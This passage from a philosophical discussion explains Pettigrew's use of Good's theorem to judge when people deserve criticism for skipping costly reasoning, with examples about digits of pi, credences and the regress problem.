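Pettigrew uses Good's theorem to answer the complaint that Hacking's rule excuses people who never bother to reason. A person should do a piece of reasoning if they expect it to improve their later decisions by more than it costs, and deserves criticism if they don't. In the example of the ten-dollar digit, someone who could do the calculation for $2 should do it, while someone for whom it would cost $20 can reasonably guess. By the same standard, Pettigrew can criticize a logic teacher, but not a beginner, for being unsure of a standard theorem, because the teacher could work through the proof again with much less effort.

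The rule fits many ordinary judgments without requiring a list of simple inferences. For example, it explains why the hiker Kelly was at fault, since she could easily have inferred in one step that she was in danger.

The expected gain isn't always a single number, because a person's credences may fit several ways of weighting the worlds they have not ruled out. The physics student's credences of 0.9 in Maxwell's equations and 0.7 in Fresnel's laws allow any weight from 0.2 to 0.3 on Maxwell's equations being true and Fresnel's laws false. Suppose the student wins $10 for saying correctly whether that combination holds. Saying "no" without checking is worth between $7 and $8, so checking gains between $2 and $3. Pettigrew requires the student to check only if the gain exceeds the cost on every weighting, so here only if checking costs less than $2.

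When no practical decision depends on the answer, Pettigrew counts the expected gain in accuracy instead. Calculating the digit of pi reduces the expected squared error by 0.90. Whether this is worth an hour's work depends on how much effort a given gain in accuracy justifies, which the theory doesn't specify.

Pettigrew's test avoids contradiction by using only worlds the person has not ruled out. It avoids the regress by judging people from outside, so they can deserve criticism for skipping a calculation even if they never asked whether it was worthwhile. This criticism is harsh when deciding whether to calculate would have taken more effort than the calculation could justify. The test could allow for this by also counting the effort of deciding, but then the regress returns.

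The test also measures the gain by the person's own credences, so it is most lenient towards overconfident people. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in each digit expects to gain $9 from the calculation. Someone with a baseless credence of 0.9 that the digit is 7 values a guess at $9, so they expect to gain only $1 from the calculation. If the calculation costs $2, then under Pettigrew's rule the first person should do it but the second need not, and the second will guess 7 and win nothing.
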